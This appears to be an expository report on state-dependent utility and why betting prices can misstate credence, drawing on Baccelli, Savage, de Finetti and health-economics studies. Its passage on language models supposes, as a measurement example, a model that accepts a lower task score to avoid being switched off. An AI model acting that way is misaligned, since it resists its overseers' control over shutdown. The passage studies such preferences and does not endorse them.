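# State-dependent utility and bets on propositions a language model cares about

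## How a bet is meant to reveal a probability

Economists, statisticians and philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the bets that person will take. This assumes that the prize is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the event happens. If the prize's value to her changes with the outcome, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility, the odds she accepts depend on both how probable she thinks the event is and how much she would want the prize in each case. Researchers have also begun to offer bets to language models, and it is much less clear what a prize is worth to a model.

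Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with an election in a remote country. An outsider who knows nothing of the country's politics stands to gain from predicting the result, so he consults a local expert. She believes that one candidate will win, but she is passionately against him. She thinks his victory would be such an irreversible disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she collected if it happened. The outsider knows none of this. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 90 percent sure the man will win. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if he wins is still worthless to her, because she would have no use for the money in that case. She would pay nothing for the ticket and would happily sell one for a cent. The outsider concludes that she gives the man no chance, and backs the wrong candidate.

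The outsider could have asked the expert what she believed. Economists have mostly preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly to make sure that the beliefs they find are ones the person is ready to act on. In this case the expert's choices predict her future bets well, but they are a very poor guide to the election, which is all the outsider wanted to know about. The expert is not being irrational. As Baccelli points out, insurance economists routinely assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health. This causes no particular trouble, because those economists are not usually trying to find out what anyone believes.

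### The terms

A handful of terms from decision theory will recur. The election supplies most of the examples.

- A *state* is one complete way things may turn out, for instance that the man wins with 53 percent of the vote on a rainy Sunday, with every other detail filled in too.
- An *event*, written E, is a set of states. "The man wins" collects all the states in which he wins, by whatever margin and in whatever weather.
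- A *prize* is what the bettor receives, such as one dollar.
- An *act* assigns a prize to every state. "A dollar if he wins, nothing if he loses" is an act, and so is "fifty cents either way".
- *Credence*, written p, is the bettor's own degree of belief that E happens, from 0 to 1. The expert's is 0.9.
- *Utility* is a number for how much the bettor values a prize. Someone who is indifferent between a sure coffee and an even chance of lunch puts the coffee halfway between lunch and nothing.
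- *Marginal utility* is the value to the bettor of one more unit of the prize. An extra dollar usually matters more to a student than to a billionaire.
- *Expected utility* is the sum, over states, of probability times utility. If a dollar has utility 1 and no dollar has utility 0, a one-dollar ticket on an event with credence 0.9 has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

In the standard theory, which Leonard Savage put into its classic form in 1954, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, lays out this theory and is unusually explicit that it assumes the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world.

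### De Finetti's price

In the late 1920s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey independently proposed that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and that it can be measured with bets. *The subjective theory* (Gillies 2000) describes the procedure as an experiment with two people. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that E will happen. Mr B names a number q. Ms A then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays her q times S, and she pays him S if E happens. Mr B is therefore buying a bet on E if S is positive and selling one if S is negative.

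Mr B has a reason to give his real estimate because he must name his number before he knows whether he will buy or sell the bet. If he knew he was going to buy, he would name a low number, and if he knew he was going to sell, he would name a high one. Gillies compares him to a stock dealer whose customer asks what a share is worth without saying whether she wants to buy or sell, so that the dealer's safest answer is what he really thinks it is worth.

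The same idea works if the bettor trades a single small ticket that pays one unit if E happens and nothing otherwise. Her betting price, q, is the price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling the ticket. If her credence in E is 0.7, she buys at 0.60, because she gains 0.40 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.60 with probability 0.3, an average gain of 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 units. At 0.80, buying would lose her 0.10 on average, so she would rather sell. At 0.70, neither buying nor selling gains her anything on average, so her betting price is 0.70, and the odds it implies, q/(1 − q), are 7 to 3.

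In general, let *a* be the marginal utility of one unit of the prize. Buying the ticket at price q changes the bettor's expected utility by

p × a(1 − q) − (1 − p) × aq = a(p − q).

This is zero exactly when q = p. Any positive value of *a* gives the same result, because *a* multiplies both the gain and the loss. An observer can therefore infer the bettor's credence from her price without knowing how much she likes money. In Neth's example, Alice cares only about money and values it linearly. If she is indifferent between 70 cents for certain and a dollar if E is true, her credence in E is 0.7. Gillies recounts that de Finetti used this method with his students, who named betting prices for Italian football matches, and that he also invited the porter, who knew more about football than anyone and nearly always did best.

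### Two assumptions

Inferring a credence from a price requires *a* to be the same number in both terms. This holds under two assumptions: that the prize has linear value, meaning each further unit is worth as much as the last, and that the value of a unit does not vary with the state. This report is about cases where the second assumption fails.

Utility is sometimes nonlinear in money, but decision theorists have decent ways of handling this. The simplest is to keep the bets small. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) consider linear utility a reasonable requirement for small stakes, and Gillies similarly argues that nobody should ask a man whose entire savings are 500 pounds to stake all of it on tomorrow's rain. Ramsey worried that people won't bother to think when the stakes are very small. Gillies replies that there is usually a size in between that holds the bettor's attention without hurting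 him financially.

Ramsey's own remedy was to work in utility instead of money. In Neth's reconstruction, the experimenter finds a good prize b, a worse prize w, and a prize m such that the bettor is indifferent between m for certain and an act that yields b if E happens and w otherwise. Then

p = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)),

where u is the bettor's utility, which the experimenter must already have measured. If m lies seven tenths of the way up from w to b in utility, the credence is 0.7, however unevenly the bettor values money.

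Neither remedy would help the outsider with his election expert. Smaller stakes don't help because, after the disaster, she is as indifferent to one dollar as to a thousand. Ramsey's formula doesn't help because it assigns the prize b a single utility u, whether she receives it in a country she still recognizes or in one she considers ruined. Savage's theory has the same limitation. As Baccelli explains, de Finetti's method required bettors with no aversion to risk, and Savage extended it to bettors with any attitude to risk, provided the attitude is the same in every state. If the marginal utility of the prize differs between E and not-E, it no longer cancels, and q differs from p by an amount that depends on the ratio of the two marginal utilities.

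The calculation also assumes that the bettor maximizes expected utility, which not everybody does. Neth describes Bob, who values money linearly and knows that a coin is fair, but will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, because he gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. De Finetti's method would give him a credence of 0.1 in heads. This problem is separate from the expert's. State-dependent utility affects both bettors like Bob and expected-utility maximizers, so it is easier to study in the standard theory.

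A more radical way out is to deny that the expert's price misses anything. If a probability were simply a betting price, her probability for the man's victory would be zero, and the outsider would have measured it correctly. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, reads de Finetti as defining probabilities by the rates at which people will bet money, even though those rates could in principle depend on how much money is worth to them in each state. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues instead that de Finetti used bets to measure opinions that exist before anyone offers a bet. His evidence is that de Finetti later worried that the measurement could go wrong, because money might not have linear value, people might not care enough about their bets, or a bookmaker on the other side might give them reasons to hide what they think. These worries would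 make no sense if the bet defined the probability. Whatever de Finetti intended, the outsider has to treat bets as measurements, because he wants to know the expert's opinion about the election.

### Betting with a language model

A language model will readily state a probability when asked, but bets are still useful because that number might be unrelated to the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and add that further training could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. They ask that a stated belief be "action-guiding", meaning that the model's choices should shift in step with it. In their tests, which involved medical diagnosis and no money, they found only small discrepancies between stated beliefs and choices for the strongest models.

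They also give an example in which belief and value are hard to tell apart. A medical system fails to ask a patient any follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat bothering the patient as undesirable. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but a developer who wants to correct it needs to know which is right. A bet on a future event raises the same question, because the choice may reflect either the bettor's probability for the event or how much the bettor values the prize.

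None of this requires a view on whether language models have conscious experiences. Ramsey observed that the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all, and he took the strength of a belief to be roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Gillies gives the example of a man cutting a slice of bread, who is quite certain that it will not poison him but feels nothing in particular about it.

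Here, a model "cares about" an outcome if its choices vary systematically with whether that outcome occurs. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly asks a model to choose between the same two uses for a donation, sometimes adding that the model will be switched off tonight and sometimes that it will keep running. If the model reliably picks one use in the first case and the other in the second, across many wordings, then it cares about being switched off. A model that regularly accepts a lower score on a task in order to stay switched on also meets the definition. A single odd choice is not enough, and neither is a statement by the model that it is afraid.

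A bet can reveal a person's credence in an outcome even if she cares about that outcome. A football supporter may badly want her team to win but find ten euros just as useful after a defeat as after a victory. She will feel the same joy or misery at the result whether or not she bets, so those feelings don't affect what the bet is worth to her, and her betting price still equals her credence. The election expert's price differs from her credence because the result she dreads would also make the money useless to her.

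## How the value of the prize enters the odds

The election expert is an extreme case, because money is worth nothing to her if the man wins. More often a prize is worth somewhat more or somewhat less if the event happens. To cover all these cases, we need only change de Finetti's calculation by giving the prize one marginal utility if E happens and another if it does not.

### The odds formula

Let a₁ be the marginal utility of the prize if E happens and a₀ its marginal utility if E does not happen. A bettor who buys a one-unit ticket at price q gains 1 − q units if E happens and loses q units otherwise. If her credence is p, her expected utility changes by

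p × a₁(1 − q) − (1 − p) × a₀q.

Her betting price is the q that makes this zero. Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = r × p/(1 − p), where r = a₁/a₀.

The *value ratio*, r, is 4 if the prize is worth four times as much to her when E happens as when it does not. Her betting odds are the odds she believes in multiplied by r. If r is 1, her price equals her credence, as de Finetti assumed.

Suppose three bettors each have a credence of 0.2 in E, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The first, whose r is 4, bets at odds of 1, a price of 0.5. The second, whose r is 1/4, bets at odds of 1/16, a price of about 0.06. The third, whose r is 0, has a price of 0, as the election expert did. An observer who took these prices for credences would wrongly conclude that the first thought E as likely as not, the second thought it very unlikely and the third thought it impossible.

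In logarithms, multiplying by r becomes adding a constant:

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log r.

The shift in log odds is the same at every credence. The shift in the price itself is large near the middle of the scale and small near the ends:

| Credence p | Price if r = 1/4 | Price if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

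Evidence changes the odds in the same way. By Bayes' rule, someone who observes something four times as likely if E is true as if it is false should multiply her odds on E by four. So a price of 0.5 could come from a bettor with credence 0.2 and a value ratio of 4, or from one who values the prize the same either way, started with credence 0.2 and then saw evidence of that strength.

An event usually contains many states, and the prize may be worth different amounts in each. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, derive the price for this general case. They multiply each state's probability by the marginal utility of money in that state. The price is the sum of these products for the states in E, divided by the sum for all states. Economists call this price a *risk-neutral probability*, because it is the credence an observer would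 ascribe to the bettor if he assumed she valued every dollar equally.

In this general case, a₁ is the average marginal utility of the prize across the states in E, weighted by each state's probability given E, and a₀ is the corresponding average for the other states. Suppose that if the man wins, the election expert is equally likely to flee abroad, where she would need money twice as much as now, or to stay at home and stop caring about money. The average of 2 and 0 is 1, so for small stakes her price would equal her credence, even though a dollar would not have its usual value to her in either case.

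### Minding the event and valuing the prize

The football supporter's misery after a defeat does not affect her decision, because she suffers it whether or not she bets. This is true however great the misery is, as long as her bet has no effect on the match. Only a change in what ten euros are worth to her would move r away from 1.

Health economists draw the same line. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, write a person's utility as

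U = γ₀S + (1 + γ₁S) × u(C),

where C is what she consumes and S is 1 if she is sick and 0 if she is well. The term γ₀ raises or lowers her utility by a fixed amount when she is sick, whatever she consumes. The term γ₁ changes what the consumption is worth. If γ₁ is −0.10, an extra dollar's worth of consumption gives her 10 percent less when she is sick than when she is well and consuming the same amount. Finkelstein and colleagues reserve the name "state dependence" for γ₁. In a bet on her falling sick, with her consumption otherwise the same in both cases, r is 1 + γ₁, or 0.9 here, and γ₀ does not appear in it. She could hate being ill more than anything else in her life and still have an r of exactly 1.

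A language model can mind an outcome without the outcome changing how much it values the prize. If a model accepts a lower score on a task to avoid being switched off, it minds the shutdown. This is not evidence about r, since the model may value a donation to charity just as much after a shutdown as before it. A test with donations is more informative. Let E be the shutdown, and suppose the model reliably gives the money to malaria nets when it is about to be switched off and to a software project when it will keep running. Then r must be higher for nets than for software, so it differs from 1 for at least one of them, and a bet on E that pays in donations to that cause will be distorted.

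### Lost wealth and useless money

Many events that people dread change what money is worth to them by making them poorer. Most people get less out of an extra dollar the more dollars they have. Economists represent this with a concave utility function. A common example is the logarithm of wealth, for which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility and the marginal utility of a dollar is 1 divided by wealth.

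Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility will have 100 dollars if E does not happen and 25 if it does. An extra dollar is worth 1/25 to her if E happens and 1/100 if it doesn't, so their ratio r is 4. If her credence in E is 0.2, she will pay up to 50 cents for a small ticket that pays a dollar if E happens. She will pay more than 20 cents because the ticket insures her against being poor, not because she thinks E is more likely.

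As she buys more tickets, her position if E happens improves and r falls. Suppose she can buy as many as she likes at 20 cents each, which is the fair price given her credence. She does best to buy 75 of them, for 15 dollars. She then has 100 − 15 = 85 dollars if E does not happen and 25 − 15 + 75 = 85 dollars if it does. A dollar is now worth the same to her either way, so she would price the next small ticket at 20 cents. Her bets reveal her credence once she is fully insured, but an observer who doesn't know what else she owns, or what insurance she already holds, cannot tell whether she has reached that point.

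The distortion arises because E affects her wealth and the value of a dollar to her depends on how wealthy she is. If each dollar were worth the same to her at any level of wealth, losing 75 of them would not change r. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examine three ways of measuring an expert's probability. If utility is linear in money, all three recover the right probability. If utility is nonlinear, a method based on lotteries still recovers it when the expert has no other stake in the event, which they call the "no-stakes condition". When the expert does have other stakes, all three methods can give the wrong answer.

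In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize if E happens and a stated chance of the same prize, and the experimenter looks for the chance that makes her indifferent. This doesn't avoid the trouble with prices, even though she never has to pay for anything. If the prize is small, the uninsured woman is indifferent when the stated chance is about 0.5. The lottery would usually pay her when she has 100 dollars, whereas the bet on E pays her only when she has 25, so she needs a much better chance in the lottery to make up for that.

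Laboratory experiments tend to assume the no-stakes condition. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2009) presents a procedure in which nine bookmakers offer a subject different odds on two outcomes, A and B, and she says which outcome she would back with each. The odds imply probabilities for A from 0.1 to 0.9. A subject who gives A a probability of 3/4 should back A with the bookmakers whose odds imply a lower probability, and B with the rest, so the point at which she switches shows the probability she gives A. The experimenters used this procedure in 2006 on questions such as whether Brazil would win the football World Cup.

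If a dollar were worth only a third as much to the subject after A, her true odds of 3 to 1 would become betting odds of 1 to 1. She would back A with the first four bookmakers, be indifferent at the fifth and back B with the last four, like someone who had no idea which outcome was more likely. Andersen and colleagues correct for risk aversion by having the subjects also choose between lotteries with known probabilities. These choices measure how the value of money falls as a person gets more of it, but not whether it also changes with the result of the World Cup. For most of their subjects, the result probably didn't affect the value of money.

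Poverty raises r, and a state in which money is useless lowers it. These effects can cancel. Suppose E costs the woman three quarters of her wealth and leaves her so depressed that anything she buys gives her a quarter of the usual benefit. The loss of wealth multiplies r by 4 and the depression divides it by 4, so r is 1 and she bets in line with her credence. Welcome events can distort bets too. If E is an inheritance that would take her from 100 dollars to 400, r is 1/4. With a credence of 0.2, she would price a ticket on the inheritance at about 0.06, and an observer might conclude that she had almost given up hope of it.

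So knowing that a bettor dislikes E does not tell an observer whether her price is too high or too low. The football supporter's price is right, the uninsured woman's is too high and the election expert's is too low, and all of them dread the event. (Many people are also reluctant to bet on something they dread even when they would need the money, which is a separate complication.)

The value ratio also gives people a reason to trade even when they agree about the facts. Suppose the uninsured woman meets a man who also has a credence of 0.2 in E but is unaffected by it. She would pay up to 50 cents for a small ticket and he would sell one for anything over 20 cents, so both gain if she buys it at 35. Someone watching the trade might think they disagreed about E. Pennock and Wellman describe this as a mixture of hedging and speculation, and consider the two motives largely inseparable. In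 their model, traders keep dealing until their risk-neutral probabilities agree, and the market price settles at that common figure, which need not match anyone's credence.

Stock markets are a large-scale example. Most investors own shares, so when the market falls they are poorer and an extra dollar is worth more to them. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, explains that the probabilities extracted from asset prices are therefore products of what investors believe and what money is worth to them in each state. Because investors tend to hold portfolios that do badly in the same states, the average outcome implied by these probabilities is systematically lower than the one they expect, which makes investors look more pessimistic than they are.

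### Mr Smith and his wife's operation

The best-known example of the problem comes from letters that the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure well, and Mrs Smith wants his opinion before deciding whether to go ahead. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks by offering him bets with prizes between 0 and 100 dollars.

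Mr Smith has a definite credence that his wife's operation will fail, and he maximizes expected utility. If she lives, x dollars have utility x for him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change the utility of money to him.

| Mr Smith if she dies | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His credence that she dies | What his bets suggest | Savage's postulate violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
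| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent answer | Fourth |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event | Third |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 | None |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 | None |

The cautious Mr Smith gives his wife an even chance of survival. Without her support he would give up his ambitious projects and become averse to risk, so x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on her survival, which is worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, than on her death, which is worth ½ × √100 = 5. With a 25-cent prize, he would rather bet on her death, which is worth ½ × √0.25 = 0.25, than on her survival, which is worth ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The decision theorist can't tell from his bets which outcome he considers more likely, because his preferred bet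 changes with the size of the prize.

In Baccelli's own example, Mr Smith can bet on her death or on an event that has one chance in ten and can only happen if she lives, such as her living and being home by Tuesday. He prefers to bet on this event when the prize is 100 dollars, but on her death when the prize is 9 dollars.

In the odds formula, his value ratio r depends on how much money he already has, because the marginal utility of √x is 1/(2√x). If he has 25 dollars, r is 0.1 and he prices a small ticket on her death at 0.09. If he has one cent, r is 5 and he prices it at 0.83. His credence is 0.5 in both cases.

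His bets violate Savage's fourth postulate, which requires that the events a person prefers to bet on do not depend on the size or kind of the prize. Baccelli agrees that this is a consistency requirement, but it concerns the consistency of the measuring method. The man would not be irrational if he became more careful with money after losing his wife.

If his wife died, the ascetic Mr Smith would withdraw from the world, spend his days in prayer, and rather not have any money. Before the operation he still prefers a sure dollar to nothing, because she has two chances in three of living, which makes the dollar's expected utility 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But a dollar that he receives only if she dies is worse than nothing, so he would rather bet on an impossible event, which never pays, than on her death. Someone who read his bets as beliefs would have to conclude that he considers her death less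 likely than something that cannot happen. Since r is −1, the odds formula gives a price of −1, which means that someone would have to pay him a dollar to accept a one-dollar ticket on her death.

The ascetic's preferences break Savage's third postulate. It requires that if a person would rather have one prize than another for certain, he also prefer it as the prize for a bet on any event that matters to his choices. Baccelli notes that the ascetic's bets still satisfy the fourth postulate, because he prefers to bet on the same events whatever the prize. Baccelli presumes that Savage and others had checked that a person can break one postulate without breaking the other. He suggests that they did not think it worth reporting, partly because economists have little reason to study people who want less money.

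The choices of the cautious and ascetic husbands at least conflict with the theory the decision theorist is using, so she will notice a problem if she offers them enough bets.

The devastated husband gives no such warning. Nothing would matter to him if his wife died, so any prize that depends on her death is worthless to him, just as winnings on the hated candidate are worthless to the election expert. He bets on her survival whatever the prize. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's theory assigns her death a probability of zero. If Mrs Smith relied on that probability, she would go into the operation thinking her husband was certain she would live, when he gives her an even chance.

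Decision theorists call an event *null* for a person if no prize that depends on it affects his choices. Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the person thinks it has no chance of happening, and "conatively null" if he thinks it may happen but would not care what he received if it did. Savage's theory treats every null event as cognitively null. The devastated husband would bet the same way in either case.

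The downhearted husband would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much, so r is 1/2. His odds on her death are 1 to 1, but he bets at 1 to 2, a price of 1/3. He prefers to bet on her survival whatever the size of the prize. Again his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the decision theorist reports that he gives his wife two chances in three of surviving.

She cannot catch the error by offering him more bets, because another Mr Smith, who really did think the chance of death was 1/3 and who valued money the same whether his wife lived or died, would make all the same choices. The problem is provably general and does not depend on the details of the example. This case is more worrying than the devastated husband's because an estimate of one in three seems plausible, whereas someone might question a probability of zero for a dangerous operation.

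### How much illness changes the value of money

Mr Smith's utilities are invented, but economists have tried to measure how health changes the value of money for real people. Illness could in principle raise or lower it. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that some goods, such as travel, are less useful to someone who is ill, while others, such as prepared meals or help with washing and dressing, are more useful.

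Economists may struggle to infer r from the insurance people buy, even though health insurance moves money from times of health to times of illness. Demand for insurance also depends on risk aversion, and estimates of that vary widely. And insurers rarely pay out more than the medical bill, so if people did want extra money when they were ill, their insurance purchases might not show it.

Finkelstein and colleagues looked at reported happiness instead. If illness lowered rich people's happiness more than poor people's, the gap between them would be narrower among the sick than among the healthy, which would suggest that money does less for people when they are ill. If illness lowered poor people's happiness more, the gap would be wider among the sick, and money would seem to do more for people when they are ill.

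Their data came from the Health and Retirement Study, which follows a representative sample of older Americans over time. They measured utility by whether people agreed with the statement "much of the time during the past week I was happy". They lacked good data on consumption, so they used long-run income instead. This works only if illness does not itself change how much people spend on other things, so they limited the sample to people with health insurance and no earnings from work, whose incomes an illness was unlikely to reduce.

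An earlier version of *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* found that when a person's number of chronic diseases rose by one standard deviation, the marginal utility of consumption fell by about 11 percent relative to its level with no chronic diseases (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 17 percent). The 2013 version gives estimates of 10 to 25 percent, which would put r between about 0.75 and 0.9 in a bet on such a decline in health.

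A yes-or-no question about happiness is a crude measure of utility. Random errors in the answers would only make the estimates less precise, but the estimates would be biased if the relationship between people's answers and their utility varied with both their health and their income. Finkelstein and colleagues tested for this and thought it unlikely to explain their result. Still, their estimate depends on treating the answers as a measure of utility, which many economists are reluctant to do.

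Other studies differ on the size and direction of the effect. Finkelstein and colleagues review earlier surveys that asked people how much money they would want for accepting a hypothetical health risk. One found no state dependence. Another found that money was worth only 8 percent as much to people with the disease in question as to people in good health. A study that inferred people's spending from changes in their assets found that money was worth more in poor health. That inference required assuming that the value of leaving money to heirs did not depend on health.

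More recent work is also divided. Blundell, Borella and colleagues (2024), in *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance*, find that American households over 65 spend differently after a bad health shock mostly because the shock lowers the marginal utility of consumption. Russo reaches the same conclusion about bad health with data from another long-running American household survey. Kools and Knoef (2017), in *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, find the opposite in Europe. They estimated how much extra income people need after a health shock to feel as well off financially as before, and used this to infer how the value of money had changed. They find that money became more valuable for people who had difficulty with basic daily activities. Read as a value of γ₁, their estimate of 0.284 would make r about 1.28.

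These studies don't all measure the same thing. Someone who can no longer dress or bathe without help has an obvious use for extra money, whereas someone with several chronic diseases may mainly have lost the ability to enjoy what she used to spend it on. The outcomes differ too. The European study measured financial wellbeing, whereas the American one measured happiness, and illness could affect these differently. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect real differences between illnesses, and no single figure should be taken as the value of r for ill health.

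For a person whose credence that she will fall ill is 0.2, an r of 0.75 gives a betting price of 0.16 and an r of 1.28 gives 0.24. These are modest errors compared with Mr Smith's. The survey figure of 8 percent would give a price of 0.02. These prices hold only if illness leaves her spending unchanged, which is roughly true of insured retired people. If she has no insurance, the illness would halve what she can spend, and her utility is logarithmic, then a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she is ill. Even if the illness also lowers that value by 11 percent, r is about 1.8 and her price is 0.31. Whether her bets make her seem too optimistic or too pessimistic about her health may therefore depend on whether she has insurance.

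## Why betting choices alone cannot separate belief from value

A single betting price gives an observer one equation, the odds formula, with two unknowns, the credence p and the value ratio r. More bets give more equations, but each new state adds two unknowns, its probability and the value of the prize there, so there are always more unknowns than equations. The downhearted Mr Smith had a double who made all the same choices with a different credence. A one-line proof shows that every bettor who maximizes expected utility has such a double for almost any credence.

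### Rescaling the utilities

Suppose a woman values an act f by its expected utility,

V(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the prize she receives in state s and the sum runs over all states. Assume for now that she gives no state a probability of zero. Now pick any other probability p′ that also gives no state zero. It need not have anything to do with her opinions. Multiply her utility in each state by p(s)/p′(s) and call the result u′ₛ. Then

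Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ p′(s) × [p(s)/p′(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ p′(s) × u′ₛ(f(s)).

The two p′ cancel, so a second woman with probabilities p′ and utilities u′ assigns every act the same expected utility as the first. The two women buy the same tickets at the same prices, for any stakes and in any combination. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the second woman satisfies every condition on choices that the first does, including all of Savage's postulates.

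Baccelli illustrates this with an event E that looks like the toss of a fair coin. For any two prizes x and y, the bettor is indifferent between "x if E happens, y if not" and "y if E happens, x if not". The obvious explanation is that she gives E a probability of 1/2, but her choices fit a probability of 1/3 equally well if her utilities are rescaled. The rescaling multiplies them by (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2 if E happens and by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4 if it does not. If ten dollars had utility 10 and nothing had utility 0, a ten-dollar bet on E now has an expected utility of 1/3 × 15 = 5, and a ten-dollar bet against E has an expected utility of 2/3 × 7.5 = 5, so she is still indifferent. In the odds formula, she thinks the odds on E are 1 to 2, but her r is 2, so she bets at even odds.

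A person who is indifferent between winning ten dollars if a coin lands heads and winning ten dollars if it lands tails may have a credence of 0.5 in heads and value the money equally either way. Her choice also fits a credence of 0.99 in heads, if the money is worth 99 times as much to her after tails as after heads. An observer would reject the second explanation for a real coin because he already knows that people don't value money this way. He did not learn this from her bets, and he has no comparable knowledge of what a stranger will want after an operation or an election. Ramsey's method starts from an event like the coin toss, which he called "ethically neutral" because the person does not mind whether it happens. But to give that event a probability of 1/2, Ramsey has to assume that the prizes are worth the same either way, which betting choices alone cannot show.

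Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that since p′ can be anything, an observer could assign the same p′ to everyone, such as one that makes all states equally probable. If one voter bets on a candidate at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the observer can assign both a credence of 0.5 and attribute the difference to value ratios of 9 and 1/9. The observer could explain everyone's bets this way without supposing that any two people disagree about a fact.

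An observer can learn much more from choices about what people want than about what they believe. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change the order of the prizes in that state, the order of the differences between them, or the person's aversion to risk. Baccelli observes that most economists need nothing else from a measure of utility, unless they are also trying to measure belief. An observer can't learn from the choices how much a dollar in one state is worth to the person compared with a dollar in another, which is what r expresses.

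### Dollars and yen

*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives a case in which rescaling the utilities is just a change of currency, though it may have looked artificial so far.

A woman bets on which of three states will hold. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. She values dollars linearly, and she is indifferent among three tickets that each pay one dollar in a different state. An experimenter who offers her these bets concludes that she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

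A second experimenter offers the same woman bets in yen. A winning one-yen ticket is worth 1/100 of a dollar to her in the first state but only 1/150 in the third, so she prefers the ticket on the first state. Her values for the three yen tickets are in the ratio 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150, or 15 to 12 to 10. Dividing each by their total, the second experimenter infers probabilities of 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

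| State | Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| Second | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| Third | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The first experimenter reports that the bettor considers the first and third states equally likely. The second reports that the bettor considers the first state 1.5 times as likely as the third. The bettor did not change her mind between the two sessions or make a mistake in either. She values both dollars and yen linearly, and her choices satisfy Savage's postulates in either currency.

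The experimenters disagree about what counts as the same prize in every state. The first treats the dollar as fixed in value and the yen as varying from state to state, and the second does the reverse. Knowing that the woman lives in Ohio and does all her shopping in dollars might favor the first, but that information doesn't come from her bets. It could also mislead, because prices in Ohio may depend on which state occurs.

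Suppose she values a bag of rice equally in all three states, and a bag costs two dollars in the first state and one dollar in the others. A ticket for a bag in the first state is then worth twice as much to her as one for a bag in either of the others. A third experimenter who paid in rice would infer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. By hypothesis these are her credences, but her bets in rice are no more consistent than her bets in dollars or yen, so he could not tell from her choices that he had picked the right prize. Paying in a standard basket of goods would correct for inflation, but it would not help if she enjoyed the basket less in one of the states, as Mr Smith would after losing his wife.

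### What Savage's postulates exclude

Savage's third and fourth postulates are often described as making utility independent of the state. The third requires that a person's preferences between prizes not reverse from one event to another. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives the example of someone who, on a stroll in the park, prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if it is sunny. These preferences violate the third postulate, as the ascetic Mr Smith's did.

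The fourth postulate requires a person to prefer the same bets whatever the prize. The cautious Mr Smith broke it, and Karni and Schmeidler show that someone buying life insurance can break it in the same way. The buyer may be more risk-averse about the money he leaves behind than about the money he will have while alive, perhaps because the living are better able to cope with a sudden loss.

If someone satisfies all the postulates, her utility for a prize x in any state where prizes matter to her can still have the form

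k(s) × u(x) + c(s),

where k(s) is a positive number and c(s) is any number at all. The term c(s) measures how much she minds the state itself, and it has no effect on her bets, like the supporter's misery after a defeat. The term k(s) stretches or shrinks the value of every prize in that state by the same factor. The value ratio between two states is the ratio of their k's.

The postulates rule out preferences that reverse between states and utilities that change shape, but they allow utility to be multiplied by a different positive factor in each state. The downhearted husband, who enjoys everything half as much, therefore satisfies them. Stricter postulates would not help, because the rescaled woman would satisfy them too. Baccelli quotes Seidenfeld and his co-authors, who call the assumption of state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

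Karni and Schmeidler weaken the fourth postulate. They divide the states into a few groups, such as those in which the insured man is alive and those in which he is dead, and require the postulate to hold only for events within a single group. Bets then fix the relative probabilities of events inside each group, but the weights of the groups remain arbitrary. We could infer from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks his wife is to come home on Tuesday rather than Wednesday if she lives, but not how likely he thinks she is to live. Even the first inference assumes that money is worth the same to him on both days, since the rescaling can be repeated within a group.

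Baccelli argues that betting choices safely support only a weak conclusion. If a person's choices depend on what she would receive if an event happened, she does not consider the event impossible. An observer could conclude this without the third or fourth postulate.

### Impossible or indifferent

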